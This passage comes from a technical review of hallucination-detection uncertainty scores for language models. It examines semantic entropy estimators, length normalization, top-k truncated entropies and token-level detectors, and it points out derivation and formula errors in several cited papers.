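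The two versions perform about equally well. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) compared them on Falcon-7B-Instruct with five sets of questions. The probability-weighted version had the higher AUROC on four, by 0.002 to 0.012, and the count-based version had the higher AUROC on the fifth, by 0.013. These differences are smaller than the standard deviations, which ranged from 0.02 to 0.04.

Counts estimate the distribution that the program samples from, which depends on the sampling settings. McCabe and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's distribution unchanged. *The Confidence Manifold* used a temperature of 0.7 and excluded the least likely tokens, so its entropies describe a narrower distribution. If three one-token answers have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces the entropy from 0.80 to 0.35. Scores from different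 settings may each rank answers well, but a threshold chosen for one setting does not carry over to another.

### Meanings that never turn up

The count-based estimate is too low on average, even if the grouping is perfect. The groups' shares vary by chance from sample to sample, and because entropy is concave, this variation lowers the average estimate. With two groups of probability 0.25 and 0.75 and ten answers, the average estimate is 0.51 and the true entropy is 0.56.

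The shortfall is much larger when there are many possible meanings. Ten answers can fall into at most ten groups, so the estimate cannot exceed log 10, or 2.30. If a model chose evenly among 100 meanings, the true entropy would be 4.61. Even with only five meanings, ten answers miss one on average if the probabilities are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, a case McCabe and colleagues consider.

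The probability-weighted version also leaves out meanings that were not sampled. When all the sampled answers share one meaning, it returns 0, whether they account for 99 percent of the model's probability or 9 percent.

To correct for missing meanings, McCabe and colleagues borrow from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species a survey has missed. The Good–Turing formula estimates coverage as

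C = 1 − f / n,

where n is the number of answers and f is the number of groups with only one answer. For groups of 7, 2 and 1, the coverage is 0.9. An estimator by Chao and Shen multiplies each group's share by the coverage, and divides each term of the entropy by the chance that a group of that size would appear in the sample at all. In this example, it raises the entropy from 0.80 to 1.00.

McCabe and colleagues also propose a hybrid estimator, which replaces the Good–Turing coverage with one based on an estimate of the total number of meanings. They tested the estimators on five models and four sets of questions, comparing scores from ten answers with the probability-weighted score from 100. The hybrid had the lowest mean squared error in all 20 combinations of model and question set. For Gemma-2 9B on biomedical questions, the error fell from 1.64 with plain counts to 0.96 with the Chao–Shen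 estimator and 0.78 with the hybrid. The score from 100 answers is also an estimate and can miss rare meanings, so these errors are measured against a larger sample's score, not the true entropy.

The derivation of the hybrid also contains a slip. McCabe and colleagues define coverage as the fraction of all possible meanings that appear in the sample, but the Good–Turing formula estimates the total *probability* of the meanings that appear. Suppose one meaning has probability 0.9 and 100 others have 0.001 each. A typical sample of ten answers contains nine with the common meaning and one with a rare meaning. The Good–Turing estimate is 0.9, very close to the two meanings' total probability of 0.901, but they make up only about 2 percent of the 101 possible meanings.

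They estimate the number of meanings by dividing the number found by the coverage, which gives 2.2 in this example instead of 101. This is valid if all meanings are equally likely, but otherwise the estimate is usually too low. The hybrid, which is best understood as a heuristic, takes the larger of this estimate and a second one derived from how strongly the answers imply one another.

The number of meanings is still a good heuristic for detecting wrong answers. Two of the estimates of it outranked all but one of the other methods that need only the text of the answers. This may also explain why the 2023 formula worked tolerably on short answers. Its value is log K plus a divergence, and log K rises with the number of groups found, which is itself a useful warning sign.

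Another method, by Aichberger and colleagues, searches for the missing meanings. It takes a first answer, replaces a token that matters to its meaning, and lets the model write the rest. If "Einstein" becomes "Schweitzer" in an answer about relativity, an uncertain model may go on to credit Schweitzer, while a confident one may write that Schweitzer did not propose the theory but Einstein did. Because the program forced the replacement, it reduces the new answer's weight by multiplying it by the probability the model gave to the replacement token. The derivation assumes that the program would always have replaced a token at the same position, which the researchers call a strong assumption.

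After ten answers on CoQA, this search had found 74 percent more groups than ordinary sampling, but the average AUROC did not change. On TriviaQA, the average AUROC rose only from 0.824 to 0.831. Evidently, a better estimate of the entropy does not necessarily help detect many more errors. *Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling* (2025) also steers the model towards varied answers. It does this mainly to save computation, because large independent samples contain many answers with the same meaning.

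*A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) instead proves that its entropy estimate converges to the true value with probability 1 as the number of answers grows. It treats the answers as points in a network, links those that seem to share a meaning, and groups them by spectral clustering, which uses the eigenvectors of a matrix describing the links. The number of groups has to come from a separate procedure, such as cross-validation. The proof is about the limit, so it does not remove the bias at ten answers. The simple count-based estimate also converges if the grouping is perfect and the number of meanings is finite. The proof adds conditions under which the effect of grouping mistakes vanishes as the number of answers grows.

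Those mistakes can instead raise the score. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that when the judging model fails to detect that two answers imply each other, it splits a group and inflates the entropy, particularly for the short answers in TriviaQA. If it wrongly separates one of ten equivalent answers from the other nine, the count-based score is 0.33 instead of 0. Missing meanings and split groups may partly cancel on average, but they affect different questions, so they can still change how the questions are ranked.

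### Which formula later papers use

Later papers generally give a correct entropy formula, often while crediting the 2023 paper. *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (2025) attributes semantic entropy to Kuhn and colleagues but uses the normalized version, which gives each group its proper weight. McCabe and colleagues cite the 2023 paper for their baseline but define it with the 2024 formula. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (2025) describes the 2023 method as the entropy of the group probabilities, which matches the 2023 paper's definition but not its estimator.

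The versions also have different names. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) reserves "semantic entropy" for the probability-weighted version and calls the count-based one "cluster-assignment entropy". McCabe and colleagues and the survey call the count-based version "discrete semantic entropy".

*Kernel Language Entropy* (2024) also builds its theory on the definition. It replaces the strict groups with degrees of similarity, stored in a matrix, and computes an entropy from the matrix's eigenvalues. It proves that semantic entropy is a special case of this entropy. For a group of m answers with total probability p, the proof uses an m-by-m block in which every entry is p/m. The block's only nonzero eigenvalue is p, so the entropy of the eigenvalues is −Σ p log p. The 2023 estimator would not fit this construction because it gives every group the same weight.

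The faulty average has largely disappeared from papers, but "semantic entropy" now refers to at least three formulas. A baseline copied from the 2023 paper is not comparable with one computed by the 2024 method. Even when a paper gives a correct formula, its code may not use it, especially if it reuses the 2023 code.

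## Length normalization: treating an average as a probability

Many hallucination scores, including common versions of semantic entropy, divide an answer's log probability by its number of tokens. This length normalization makes answers of different lengths easier to compare, but the result is an average over tokens, not the probability of the answer. That is harmless in a score that only ranks answers, but some papers rescale these averages and put them into an entropy formula, which needs real probabilities.

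### From a product to an average

A long answer has a low sequence probability even if the model gives every token a high probability, because each token multiplies the sequence probability by a number below 1. Ten tokens with probability 0.9 each give 0.35, and 200 such tokens give about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. A fixed threshold on sequence probability would flag almost every long answer.

Researchers in machine translation encountered this problem early. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) cites Murray and Chiang (2018) on translation models that gave long outputs disproportionately low probabilities. The usual fix is to average the tokens' log probabilities instead of adding them. Papers on uncertainty in language models generally cite Malinin and Gales (2021), *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, for applying this fix to entropies estimated from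 sampled outputs.

Exponentiating the average of N log probabilities gives

P(answer)^(1/N),

which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. For "The Gangster" in the first section, the sequence probability was 0.60 over three tokens, including the end marker, and the geometric mean is 0.84. That is the probability each token would need if all three were equally likely and their product were still 0.60. The chance that the model writes the answer remains 0.60.

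The geometric means of token probabilities do not form a probability distribution over answers, because they can add to more than 1. Suppose a model writes strings of exactly ten tokens, and each token is one of two equally likely symbols. Each of the 1,024 possible strings has probability 1/1,024, and these probabilities add to 1. The geometric mean of the token probabilities is ½ for every string, so the geometric means add to 512.

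### Rescaling the averages

Dividing the geometric means by their total makes them add to 1, but it does not recover the model's probabilities. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to a one-token answer and 0.001 to a ten-token answer with a different meaning.

| | One-token answer | Ten-token answer | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.6 | 0.001 | |
| Sequence probability, rescaled | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.012 |
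| Geometric mean | 0.6 | 0.50 | |
| Geometric mean, rescaled | 0.545 | 0.455 | 0.69 |

The model is 600 times as likely to write the first answer as the second, yet the entropy in the last row is close to the maximum for two answers. If the one-token answer had a probability of 0.4 instead, the ten-token answer would get the larger share, even though the model would still be 400 times as likely to write the one-token answer.

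Raising a probability to the power 1/N is the same as applying a temperature of N. Length normalization therefore gives each answer a temperature equal to its length in tokens. A 200-token answer gets a temperature of 200, while a temperature of 2 was enough to flatten the distribution noticeably in the first section.

### A creativity score that takes both steps

*Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (Tan, Choy and colleagues, 2026) uses semantic entropy to measure creativity instead of error, because a wide spread of answers can be a good sign in an open-ended task. At each step of a solution, the model proposes ten continuations, and a program groups them by meaning. The main text defines log P as the sum of an answer's token log probabilities, but an appendix uses the same symbol for their mean. The two definitions agree only for one-token answers.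 The appendix then divides each group's total by the sum of all the totals and computes the entropy of the result.

Tan and colleagues say that without length normalization, long answers would contribute too much to the entropy. This applies to a plain average of −log P over samples, which grows with length. But their entropy formula multiplies each group's −log P by P, so a very low probability also reduces the group's weight. They attribute the low probability of long answers to conditional independence between tokens, but their formula for an answer's probability conditions each token on all the earlier ones. The product of token probabilities falls with length whether or not the tokens are independent.

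On a set of practical puzzles, the average scores of 14 models all lie between 1.96 and 2.19, close to the maximum of log 10, or 2.30. The ten geometric means are probably similar, because they come from one model continuing one prompt. If so, each group's share is close to the fraction of the ten continuations it contains, and the score is close to the count-based semantic entropy of the previous section. It also avoids most of the double counting described there.

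The score can be useful even though its derivation is wrong. It matched people's judgements of which model had broader ideas more closely than four other diversity measures did, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.56, against 0.49 for the next best. Tan and colleagues also cite its strong correlation with the number of groups as evidence that it measures flexible thinking. That evidence is weaker, because a score built almost entirely from group sizes would correlate with the number of groups anyway.

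### Programs too long for their probabilities

Sharma and David (2025), in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, apply the same two steps to computer programs, which they group by behaviour. They do this to avoid a numerical error. A program of about 200 tokens can have a probability so small that a computer rounds it to 0, and if this happens to every program in the sample, rescaling divides 0 by 0.

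Length normalization prevents the error but changes the quantity. Subtracting the largest log probability from all of them before exponentiating also prevents the error, and it leaves the shares exact. For one task, GPT-3.5 wrote three correct programs with log probabilities of −584.9, −582.3 and −624.1. Subtracting −582.3, exponentiating and dividing by the total gives shares of 0.07, 0.93 and almost 0. The published length-normalized shares are 0.39, 0.33 and 0.28, so the first program has the largest share although the model was 13 times as likely to write the second.

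For the same task, a weaker model, CodeGen, wrote three different wrong programs with log probabilities of −442.5, −850.4 and −917.7. The first is about 10¹⁷⁷ times as likely as the second, but the published shares are 0.9995, 0.0004 and 0.0001. Dividing each log probability by 52, exponentiating, and rescaling the results to sum to 1 reproduces these shares, and 52 tokens is a plausible length for programs of this size.

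The paper's entropy formula is also wrong. It sums −log p over the groups without multiplying each term by p, which repeats the equal weighting in the 2023 semantic entropy estimator. For the three wrong programs it gives 7.4 in base-10 logarithms, which Sharma and David interpret as high uncertainty. The entropy of the published shares is 0.002 in the same units, which would mean near certainty. The example therefore shows high uncertainty, as intended, only because the formula omits the weights.

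Sharma and David also tried ignoring the model's probabilities and giving each of five sampled programs a weight of 1/5. This is the count-based estimate from the previous section, so it doesn't need the uniform distribution they say they assume. For long texts, counts are also more useful than exact shares, because exact shares often give almost all the weight to one program.

The two versions performed about equally well. On easy problems, the correlation between the score and the share of tests passed for GPT-3.5 was −0.56 with length normalization and −0.51 with equal weights; for CodeGen, it was −0.24 and −0.31. The published entropy formula may help explain why the probabilities mattered so little. With equal weights and five programs, it gives 0 for one group, 1.4 or 1.8 for two, 3.4 or 3.7 for three, 5.7 for four and 8.0 for five. It therefore ranks problems by the number of groups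 and uses group sizes only to break ties. Sharma and David leave open whether the number of groups alone predicts correctness, but their equal-weight result comes close to answering that question.

### Different quantities under one name

"Length-normalized entropy" can refer to several calculations. Suppose a model writes two tokens. The first is A with probability 0.8 or B with probability 0.2. After A, the second is certain, and after B, it is one of four equally likely tokens. The five possible answers have an entropy of 0.78. If the model writes the answer beginning with A, four length-normalized scores are as follows.

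| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Mean of −log probability over the tokens of the answer | 0.11 |
| Mean entropy of the next-token distributions along the answer | 0.25 |
| Mean of −log probability per token, averaged over many sampled answers | 0.39 |
| Entropy of the rescaled geometric means of all five answers | 1.39 |

The third value is half the true entropy because every answer here has two tokens. If answers differ in length, the average is no longer the entropy divided by any single length. The last value is larger than the true entropy because the four unlikely answers together get half the weight.

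Vashurin and colleagues define the first three separately, as perplexity, mean token entropy and Monte Carlo normalized sequence entropy, and associate the third with Malinin and Gales. Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026), in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, cite the same work by Malinin and Gales for "token-level entropy". They list a baseline as "length-normalized entropy" and shorten it to "Entropy" in their results table, where its AUROC ranges from 0.505 to 0.795. Readers need to find out which formula was used before they can compare these results with another paper's baseline.

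Signs can also cause confusion. Vashurin and colleagues use the name "maximum sequence probability" for the negative log probability, so a higher value means a less likely answer. Tan and colleagues print the same eight correlations between semantic entropy and novelty in two tables, but they are positive in one and negative in the other. One table probably gives rank 1 to the most novel answer, but neither table includes an explanation. The second table also lists correlations for ordinary entropy, which range from −0.400 to 0.519. Without knowing the sign convention, a reader cannot tell which of these favour ordinary entropy.

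### When an average is good enough

A program that only ranks answers does not need probabilities. As the first section explained, AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. It is high when wrong answers tend to have lower geometric means than correct ones, even if the means of all possible answers add to 512 instead of 1.

*A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) compared seven uncertainty scores in 12 combinations of model and question set, with people judging the answers. Length-normalized log probability ranked first in two combinations and last in none, while raw log probability ranked first in one. Predictive entropy, whose name is much more accurate, ranked last in nine. Each combination had only 100 questions, so the exact ranks are uncertain, but a sound derivation clearly did not guarantee a good ranking.

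The most careful account of what length normalization costs comes from Lau, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *UMPIRE*, a method for models that answer questions about images, audio and video. It samples several answers and adds two terms. One grows as the answers' internal representations spread out. The other is the average of 1 − p, where p is an answer's sequence probability, multiplied by a constant that balances the two terms. That average estimates the quadratic entropy,

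1 − Σ p²,

which is the chance that two independently sampled answers are different. In the example with A and B, it is 0.35.

For very long answers, p is so close to 0 that 1 − p is always about 1, and the second term no longer distinguishes between questions. Lau and colleagues therefore recommend the raw probability for short answers and the geometric mean for long ones. They report that with the geometric mean, the split into two terms still holds, as do the results about the spread of representations and the proof that the score converges as the number of samples grows. The interpretation as quadratic entropy and three theorems that depend on it no longer hold.

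One of those three theorems is that the quadratic entropy is an upper limit on how much the answers vary in meaning, because answers that differ in meaning must be different answers. If the five answers in the example all have different meanings, the chance that two samples differ in meaning is 0.35. With geometric means, the second term averages only 0.24, so it is no longer an upper limit.

Length normalization affected UMPIRE's performance much less than its theory. On five sets of short-answer questions, it changed the AUROC by between −0.010 and +0.003. The change was small partly because the answers are short, and the normalized and unnormalized values are identical for a one-token answer. Calibration changed more, but in no consistent direction. The expected calibration error rose from 0.038 to 0.062 on one set and fell from 0.042 to 0.019 on another.

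Lau and colleagues also tested the length-normalized version on reasoning that averaged 1,740 tokens, where it reached an AUROC of 0.745 on one benchmark and 0.740 on the other. They do not report the raw version's results for this test. With raw probabilities, the second term would be nearly constant, so the spread of representations would determine the ranking. The best competing method, which also measures that spread but uses no probabilities, reached 0.724 and 0.725. The geometric means may therefore have added about 0.02 to the AUROC, which would be a practical reason to keep them even though the theorems no longer apply.

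### The length bias that remains

Dividing by the number of tokens is a poor way even to remove the effect of length. Vashurin and colleagues measured how several scores change with output length, using up to three models and 2,000 examples from each of ten datasets. The table gives the fitted slopes for Llama 3.1 8B on three of the datasets. A positive slope means longer outputs appear more uncertain.

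| | German–English translation (WMT14) | News summaries (XSum) | Math problems (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log sequence probability | 0.445 | 0.142 | 0.418 |
| The same, divided by length | −0.076 | −0.261 | −0.109 |
| Mean token entropy | −0.113 | −0.283 | −0.098 |
| Length-normalized average over samples | −0.006 | −0.026 | 0.096 |

Dividing by length reverses the bias, so longer outputs appear more certain. For summaries, the reversed bias is almost twice as large as the original. The average over several samples has much less bias in translation and summaries, but not in math.

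To see how the reversal can happen, suppose every answer contains one doubtful token with probability 0.5, such as a name or a date, and all its other tokens have probability 0.99. The geometric mean is 0.70 for a two-token answer and 0.96 for a 20-token answer. The doubtful token has the same probability in both, but the additional tokens raise the mean of the longer answer. This is a serious weakness in a hallucination score, because a long answer with one invented detail can look safer than a short answer with the same detail.

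Dividing by length is the right correction only if −log P is proportional to length on average. In this example, −log P is a fixed 0.68 plus 0.01 per token. Vashurin and colleagues instead fit a straight line with an intercept to the scores and lengths of a training set, then subtract the line's prediction from each new score. The residual measures how uncertain an answer looks compared with other answers of the same length. In the example, it is 0 for both answers, as it should be. The correction needs no graded answers, and the residual is clearly not a probability, since it can be negative.

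They evaluated the result by rejecting the most uncertain outputs first and measuring how much the average quality of the rest improved. Random rejection scores 0 on this scale and perfect rejection scores 1. Averaged over the translation tests and models, with quality measured by the automatic metric COMET, the correction raised this score by 0.09 for −log sequence probability, 0.05 for the version divided by length and 0.08 for mean token entropy. It raised the score by only 0.02 for the length-normalized average over samples, which had less bias to remove.

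Dividing by length was much less reliable. With Llama on the eight translation sets, it improved the same measure on three, worsened it on four and left it unchanged on one. The changes ranged from a gain of 0.33 on Finnish to a loss of 0.11 on one of the Russian sets. This fits the comparison in the first section, where perplexity also did worse than sequence probability.

A score should still depend on length if longer answers really are worse. On GSM8K, accuracy falls as solutions get longer, because harder problems need more steps. Here Vashurin and colleagues also fit a line to quality against length and build that trend back into the score. This fit does require graded answers.

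For translation they skip this step, saying that in most cases quality has no statistically significant relationship with length. But 45 of the 72 tests in their appendix have p-values below 0.05, which contradicts this claim. The slopes for quality are small compared with those for −log sequence probability, but many are as large as those for the length-normalized scores. On one German–English set, the COMET slope for Llama is −0.176, while the slope for the score divided by length is −0.046. The correction still improved results on that set, from 0.41 to 0.46, but it may have removed some useful information along with the bias.

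The quality measures are also automatic, so they may have their own length bias. Ilia and Aziz cite Santilli and colleagues (2025), who found that answer length biases both uncertainty scores and the automated judges that grade answers. If a judge unfairly marks down long answers, a score that assigns them high uncertainty will seem to detect errors. Of the 67 papers Ilia and Aziz surveyed, 61 used an automated judge, and only 14 of those compared it with human judgements.

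Vashurin and colleagues use "perplexity" to mean the average of −log probability per token, but it normally means the exponential of that average. Without regression, both versions rank answers the same way. Applying the regression correction to perplexity in the usual sense produces a different score, which can rank the answers differently, because subtracting a straight line from the exponentials leaves different residuals.

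## Token-level detectors: treating part of a distribution as the whole

Averaging uncertainty over a long answer can hide a single uncertain token. Token-level detectors score each token separately, and many then combine the scores for a word, a name or a sentence. Two kinds of missing probability can distort these scores. Commercial interfaces return probabilities for only a few of the possible next tokens, and the usual calculation of a word's probability leaves out the chance that the word ends where it does.

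### Scoring a token, then a name

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) explains the idea with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model should give "footballer" a high probability. After "John Smith is a", it will probably spread its probability over many professions, and the one it writes is likely to be wrong.

A detector can measure uncertainty at a token with −log p, where p is the probability of the token the model wrote, or with the entropy of the distribution that token came from. The entropy is the same whichever token the model picks. If the possible tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.80, while −log p is 0.36 for the first token and 2.30 for the last.

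The difference matters when a model scores supplied text. *HD-NDEs* (2025) tested detectors on statements such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The model's distribution is the same for both statements at the first word where they differ, so entropy can distinguish them only at later tokens. Across four subjects and six models, average entropy had AUROCs of 0.451 to 0.564 and average probability had AUROCs of 0.494 to 0.612. Average probability did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons.

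The usual ways of combining tokens can also disagree. Suppose an answer contains a three-token date and a one-token name.

| | Token probabilities | Mean of −log p | Maximum | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.84 | 2.30 | 2.51 |
| Name | 0.3 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

The name looks more doubtful by the mean, but the date looks more doubtful by the maximum or the sum. Only the sum equals the negative log probability of the whole phrase. The maximum is good at finding a single doubtful token, but a longer text has more chances to contain a high value.

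### Entropy from a few tokens

OpenAI and DeepSeek return log probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, according to *Certain but not Probable?* (2025). Many detectors compute an entropy from such a list. Suppose an interface returns five tokens with a probability of 0.12 each, which leaves 0.4 for all other tokens.

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Sum of −p log p over the five tokens | 1.27 |
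| Entropy after rescaling the five to add to 1 | 1.61 |
| Entropy with the missing 0.4 treated as one token | 1.64 |
| True entropy if four other tokens have 0.1 each | 2.19 |
| True entropy if 50,000 other tokens share the 0.4 equally | 5.97 |

If the interface returns the most likely tokens, none of the first three results can exceed the true entropy. But they can be far below it, and the partial sum is least accurate when the model is most uncertain. If all 50,000 tokens in a vocabulary are equally likely, the true entropy is 10.8, but the top five tokens contribute only 0.001. The partial sum therefore gives a uniform distribution almost the same score as a distribution with no uncertainty.

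Rescaling avoids that failure but hides how much probability is missing. Five tokens at 0.2 each and five at 0.12 each both give an entropy of 1.61 after rescaling. The first five hold all the probability, so 1.61 is correct, but the second five hold only 0.6 of it, and the entropy of their full distribution may be 5.97.

The returned probabilities contain more information than either formula uses. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026) points out that they determine the missing total exactly, and that no hidden token can be more likely than the last one returned. In the example, every hidden token therefore has a −log p of at least 2.12. Multiplying this by the missing 0.4 and adding the partial sum shows that the true entropy is also at least 2.12 (the match is a coincidence).

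A program can also report that its result is a lower bound. *Tokenization counts* (2024), a study of arithmetic, does this for an entropy based on five tokens. *Entropy Heat-Mapping* (2025), which looks for errors in text read from images, treats the hidden tokens as a single token and shows that the result cannot exceed the true entropy.

### Which detectors do this, and what it costs

SelfCheckGPT's formula for entropy sums over the whole vocabulary, but the experiment used only the top five tokens, as Manakul and colleagues mention when they report the results. They found that token probability detected false sentences by GPT-3 better than entropy did. Because the probabilities were exact but the entropies were approximate, the comparison does not establish that entropy is the weaker signal.

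In *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*, Moslonka, Garnier and colleagues (2025) also use the partial sum, and they say so. Averaging it over the answer's tokens, with 15 tokens per position, gave AUROCs of 0.746 to 0.814 on TriviaQA for four models. A trained version, which weights each rank separately and also includes the highest value at each rank, reached 0.820 to 0.858.

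Across 180,000 positions in text from Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, the median missing probability with ten tokens was below 0.0001. Even if all 131,072 tokens in the vocabulary shared that amount equally, it would add only about 0.002 to the entropy. However, the median is a poor guide to the uncertain positions, which are the ones a detector needs to find.

Their upper limit on the missing entropy is too low for such positions. They assume that only 50 tokens are possible, because their program samples from the top 50. But they also explain that interfaces usually compute the returned probabilities from the raw logits, when every token is still possible. In the five-token example, their formula limits the missing entropy to 1.89, but it could be 4.69.

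The printed formula for training the weighted version contains another slip. If w is the weighted score and σ is the function that converts it to a probability, the two outcomes should have probabilities σ(w) and 1 − σ(w), but the paper has σ(1 − w) for the second. At w = 0, the printed values are 0.50 and 0.73, which add to 1.23 instead of 1. Moslonka and colleagues call this a logistic regression loss, so their code may well use the standard formula.

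Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026) disclose in *HALT* that they rescale the top 20 probabilities. Their detector is a small neural network that reads the log probabilities in order, along with two entropies and other features. Its F1, averaged over correct and hallucinated answers, rose from 0.593 with one token per position to 0.635 with five and 0.670 with 20. The detector scored 3.5 points lower with five tokens than with 20, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of truncating the entropy.

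They argue that the top 20 tokens closely approximate the full entropy because they cover 95 to 99.7 percent of the probability in 12 models. Coverage alone does not show this, because a missing 5 percent can add as much as 0.73 nats to the entropy if it is spread evenly over 100,000 tokens. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026), a paper on training, gives stronger support by measuring directly, and found a correlation of 0.999 between entropy from 20 tokens and the exact value. The 20-token entropy could still be consistently too low, but that would do little harm to a ranking.

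HALT also includes average top-20 entropy as a separate baseline. On two test sets, the entropy score has AUROCs of 0.539 and 0.370, while perplexity has 0.461 and 0.630. On each set, the two AUROCs add to exactly 1.000, as they would if the scores ranked the answers in opposite orders. Two different measures of uncertainty are unlikely to do this by chance on both sets. Most likely, both rows contain the same score with opposite signs, in which case they can't be used to measure how much truncation hurts performance.

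Friel and Sanyal (2023), in *ChainPoll*, accurately call their approximation from an incomplete list of token probabilities "pseudo-entropy". Its highest value in an answer had an AUROC of only 0.550 over four datasets, although it was the best probability-based score they tried. Their company's method, which asks a model several times whether the answer contains a hallucination, reached 0.781. Without the full distributions, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from the missing tokens.

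The loss is therefore probably small on average with 20 tokens, but it could be substantial with five. This would be easy to test directly on an open model by computing the AUROC of the full entropy and of both truncated versions on the same answers.

### The missing end of a word

As discussed in the first section, multiplying token probabilities overestimates the probability of some words, because most current tokenizers mark where a word begins but not where it ends. The token "mat", for example, can be a whole word or the start of "matron".

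Oh and Schuler (2024) prove in *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* that word probabilities computed by multiplying token probabilities can add to more than 1. If a model gives "mat" probability 1 and then gives "ron" probability 1, the product is 1 for both "mat" and "matron".

The correction multiplies the probability of a word's tokens by the probability that the word ends after them. Suppose that after "I was a", where a new word is certain to start, the token "mat" has probability 0.01. After "mat", the token "ron" has probability 0.95, and tokens that start a new word have 0.05 in total. If "matron" always ends after "ron", the corrected probability is 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 for "mat" and 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0095 for "matron". Without the correction, "mat" has probability 0.01 and looks slightly more likely than "matron", which is actually 19 times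 as likely.

The correction also moves the blame between neighbouring words. These are the values of −log p for "mat in":

| | "mat" | "in" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 4.6 | 3.7 | 8.3 |
| Corrected | 7.6 | 0.7 | 8.3 |

A detector with a threshold of 3.5 would flag both words without the correction and only "mat" with it. The correction does not change the total, so the error hardly affects a score for a whole answer. The error matters for detectors that flag individual words or names.

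The published tests use reading times, because people tend to read improbable words more slowly. Pimentel and Meister found that corrected probabilities predicted reading times slightly better. The gain was significant for only a few individual language models, but it was significant on all four datasets when they pooled the models. Oh and Schuler found that the correction made predictions worse on two of those datasets. They suspect the results differ because the two studies included different additional variables in their statistical models.

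Oh and Schuler also examined sentences that mislead the reader because a comma is missing. The language model assigns a high probability to a comma after "room", so when the comma is missing, the uncorrected calculation lowers the probability of the next word, "turned". The correction lowers the probability of "room" instead, which reduced the predicted slowdown over the following words.

There appears to be no published test of the correction on hallucination scores. Oh and Schuler exclude question answering from their claims, and Pimentel and Meister call for studies in other areas of language processing. The correction is hard to apply through a commercial interface because it needs the total probability of all tokens that can start a word. If the interface returns probabilities for only 20 tokens, a program can only calculate upper and lower limits on that total, which differ by at most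 the combined probability of the missing tokens.

### HalluEntity: finding the false details in a biography

*HalluEntity* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) tests how well token scores locate false details. It divides 157 biographies written by GPT-3.5 into 18,785 short units, called entities. In "Lanny Flaherty is an American actor born on December 18, 1949", for example, "American" is correct and the date is false. GPT-4o labeled the entities using an existing list of checked facts, and the researchers verified the labels by hand. About 15 percent of the entities were hallucinated.

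An entity's score is the mean of its tokens' scores, which leaves out the probability that the entity's last word ends there. Yeh and colleagues scored the biographies with 17 language models and found that probability and entropy flagged too many entities. Two methods that adjust the scores for context, SAR and Focus, did best. SAR produced the fewest false positives but missed the most hallucinations. It gives a token little weight if deleting it barely changes the sentence's meaning, as with "Santa" in "Santa Cruz".

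All the methods did poorly on biographies in which less than 10 percent of the entities were hallucinated. Their F1 was around 0.2, even at the threshold that maximized it. Flagging every entity would give an F1 of 0.18 at a hallucination rate of 10 percent, and less at lower rates.

The choice of scoring models may be partly responsible. These models did not write the biographies, so their probabilities measure how unlikely GPT-3.5's text is under the scoring models, not how uncertain GPT-3.5 was. Manakul and colleagues found that GPT-3's own probabilities detected its errors noticeably better than LLaMA's did.

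### The Calibrated Entropy Score: a detector with a stated test

Most detectors leave it unclear what a normal score would be. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, define it from answers that a judge has marked as correct. They pool the entropies of all the tokens in those answers and let F(z) be the share that are no higher than z. The Calibrated Entropy Score of a new answer is

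√(F(mean entropy) × F(maximum entropy)).

If the mean is higher than 80 percent of the reference entropies and the maximum is higher than 99 percent of them, the score is 0.89. A high score counts against the hypothesis being tested, that the new answer's token entropies are independent draws from the reference distribution.

Stating the hypothesis lets readers check the assumptions. Villani and colleagues acknowledge that token entropies are not strictly independent and test how much this matters. They also prove bounds on the error rates, whereas a plain average of entropies comes with no such bounds.

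The score is not an error probability, so a threshold of 0.95 does not mean 5 percent false alarms. If ties are negligible, the maximum of m independent draws has an average F of m/(m + 1). This average is 0.83 for a correct answer of five tokens and 0.99 for one of 100, so a fixed threshold flags long correct answers more often than short ones.

The guarantee is also weak at realistic lengths. If the threshold corresponds to a mean entropy g above the reference mean, the false alarm rate is at most

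exp(−2mg² / (log d)²),

where d is the vocabulary size. For g = 0.5 and a vocabulary of 131,072, the limit is 70 percent at 100 tokens and 40 percent at 256, the longest answers in the experiments. It reaches 5 percent only at about 830 tokens. With entropies from the top 20 tokens, which the method allows, log 20 replaces log d and the limit at 100 tokens falls to 0.4 percent. The truncated entropy gets the better guarantee because its range is smaller, though g may shrink as well.

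The proof that both error rates vanish as answers get longer also requires that hallucinated answers can reach token entropies that correct answers never reach.

Villani and colleagues tested ten models on eight sets of questions. They argue that the shape of the entropy distribution carries information beyond its mean, because correct and hallucinated answers differed significantly in all 80 combinations of model and question set after they subtracted each group's mean. Before subtraction, the difference was significant in 72. But subtracting the means can itself create a difference. Suppose 60 percent of the tokens in both groups have an entropy of 0, and the group means are 0.2 and 0.3. Subtraction moves those tokens to −0.2 in one group and −0.3 in the other, so values that were identical no longer match.

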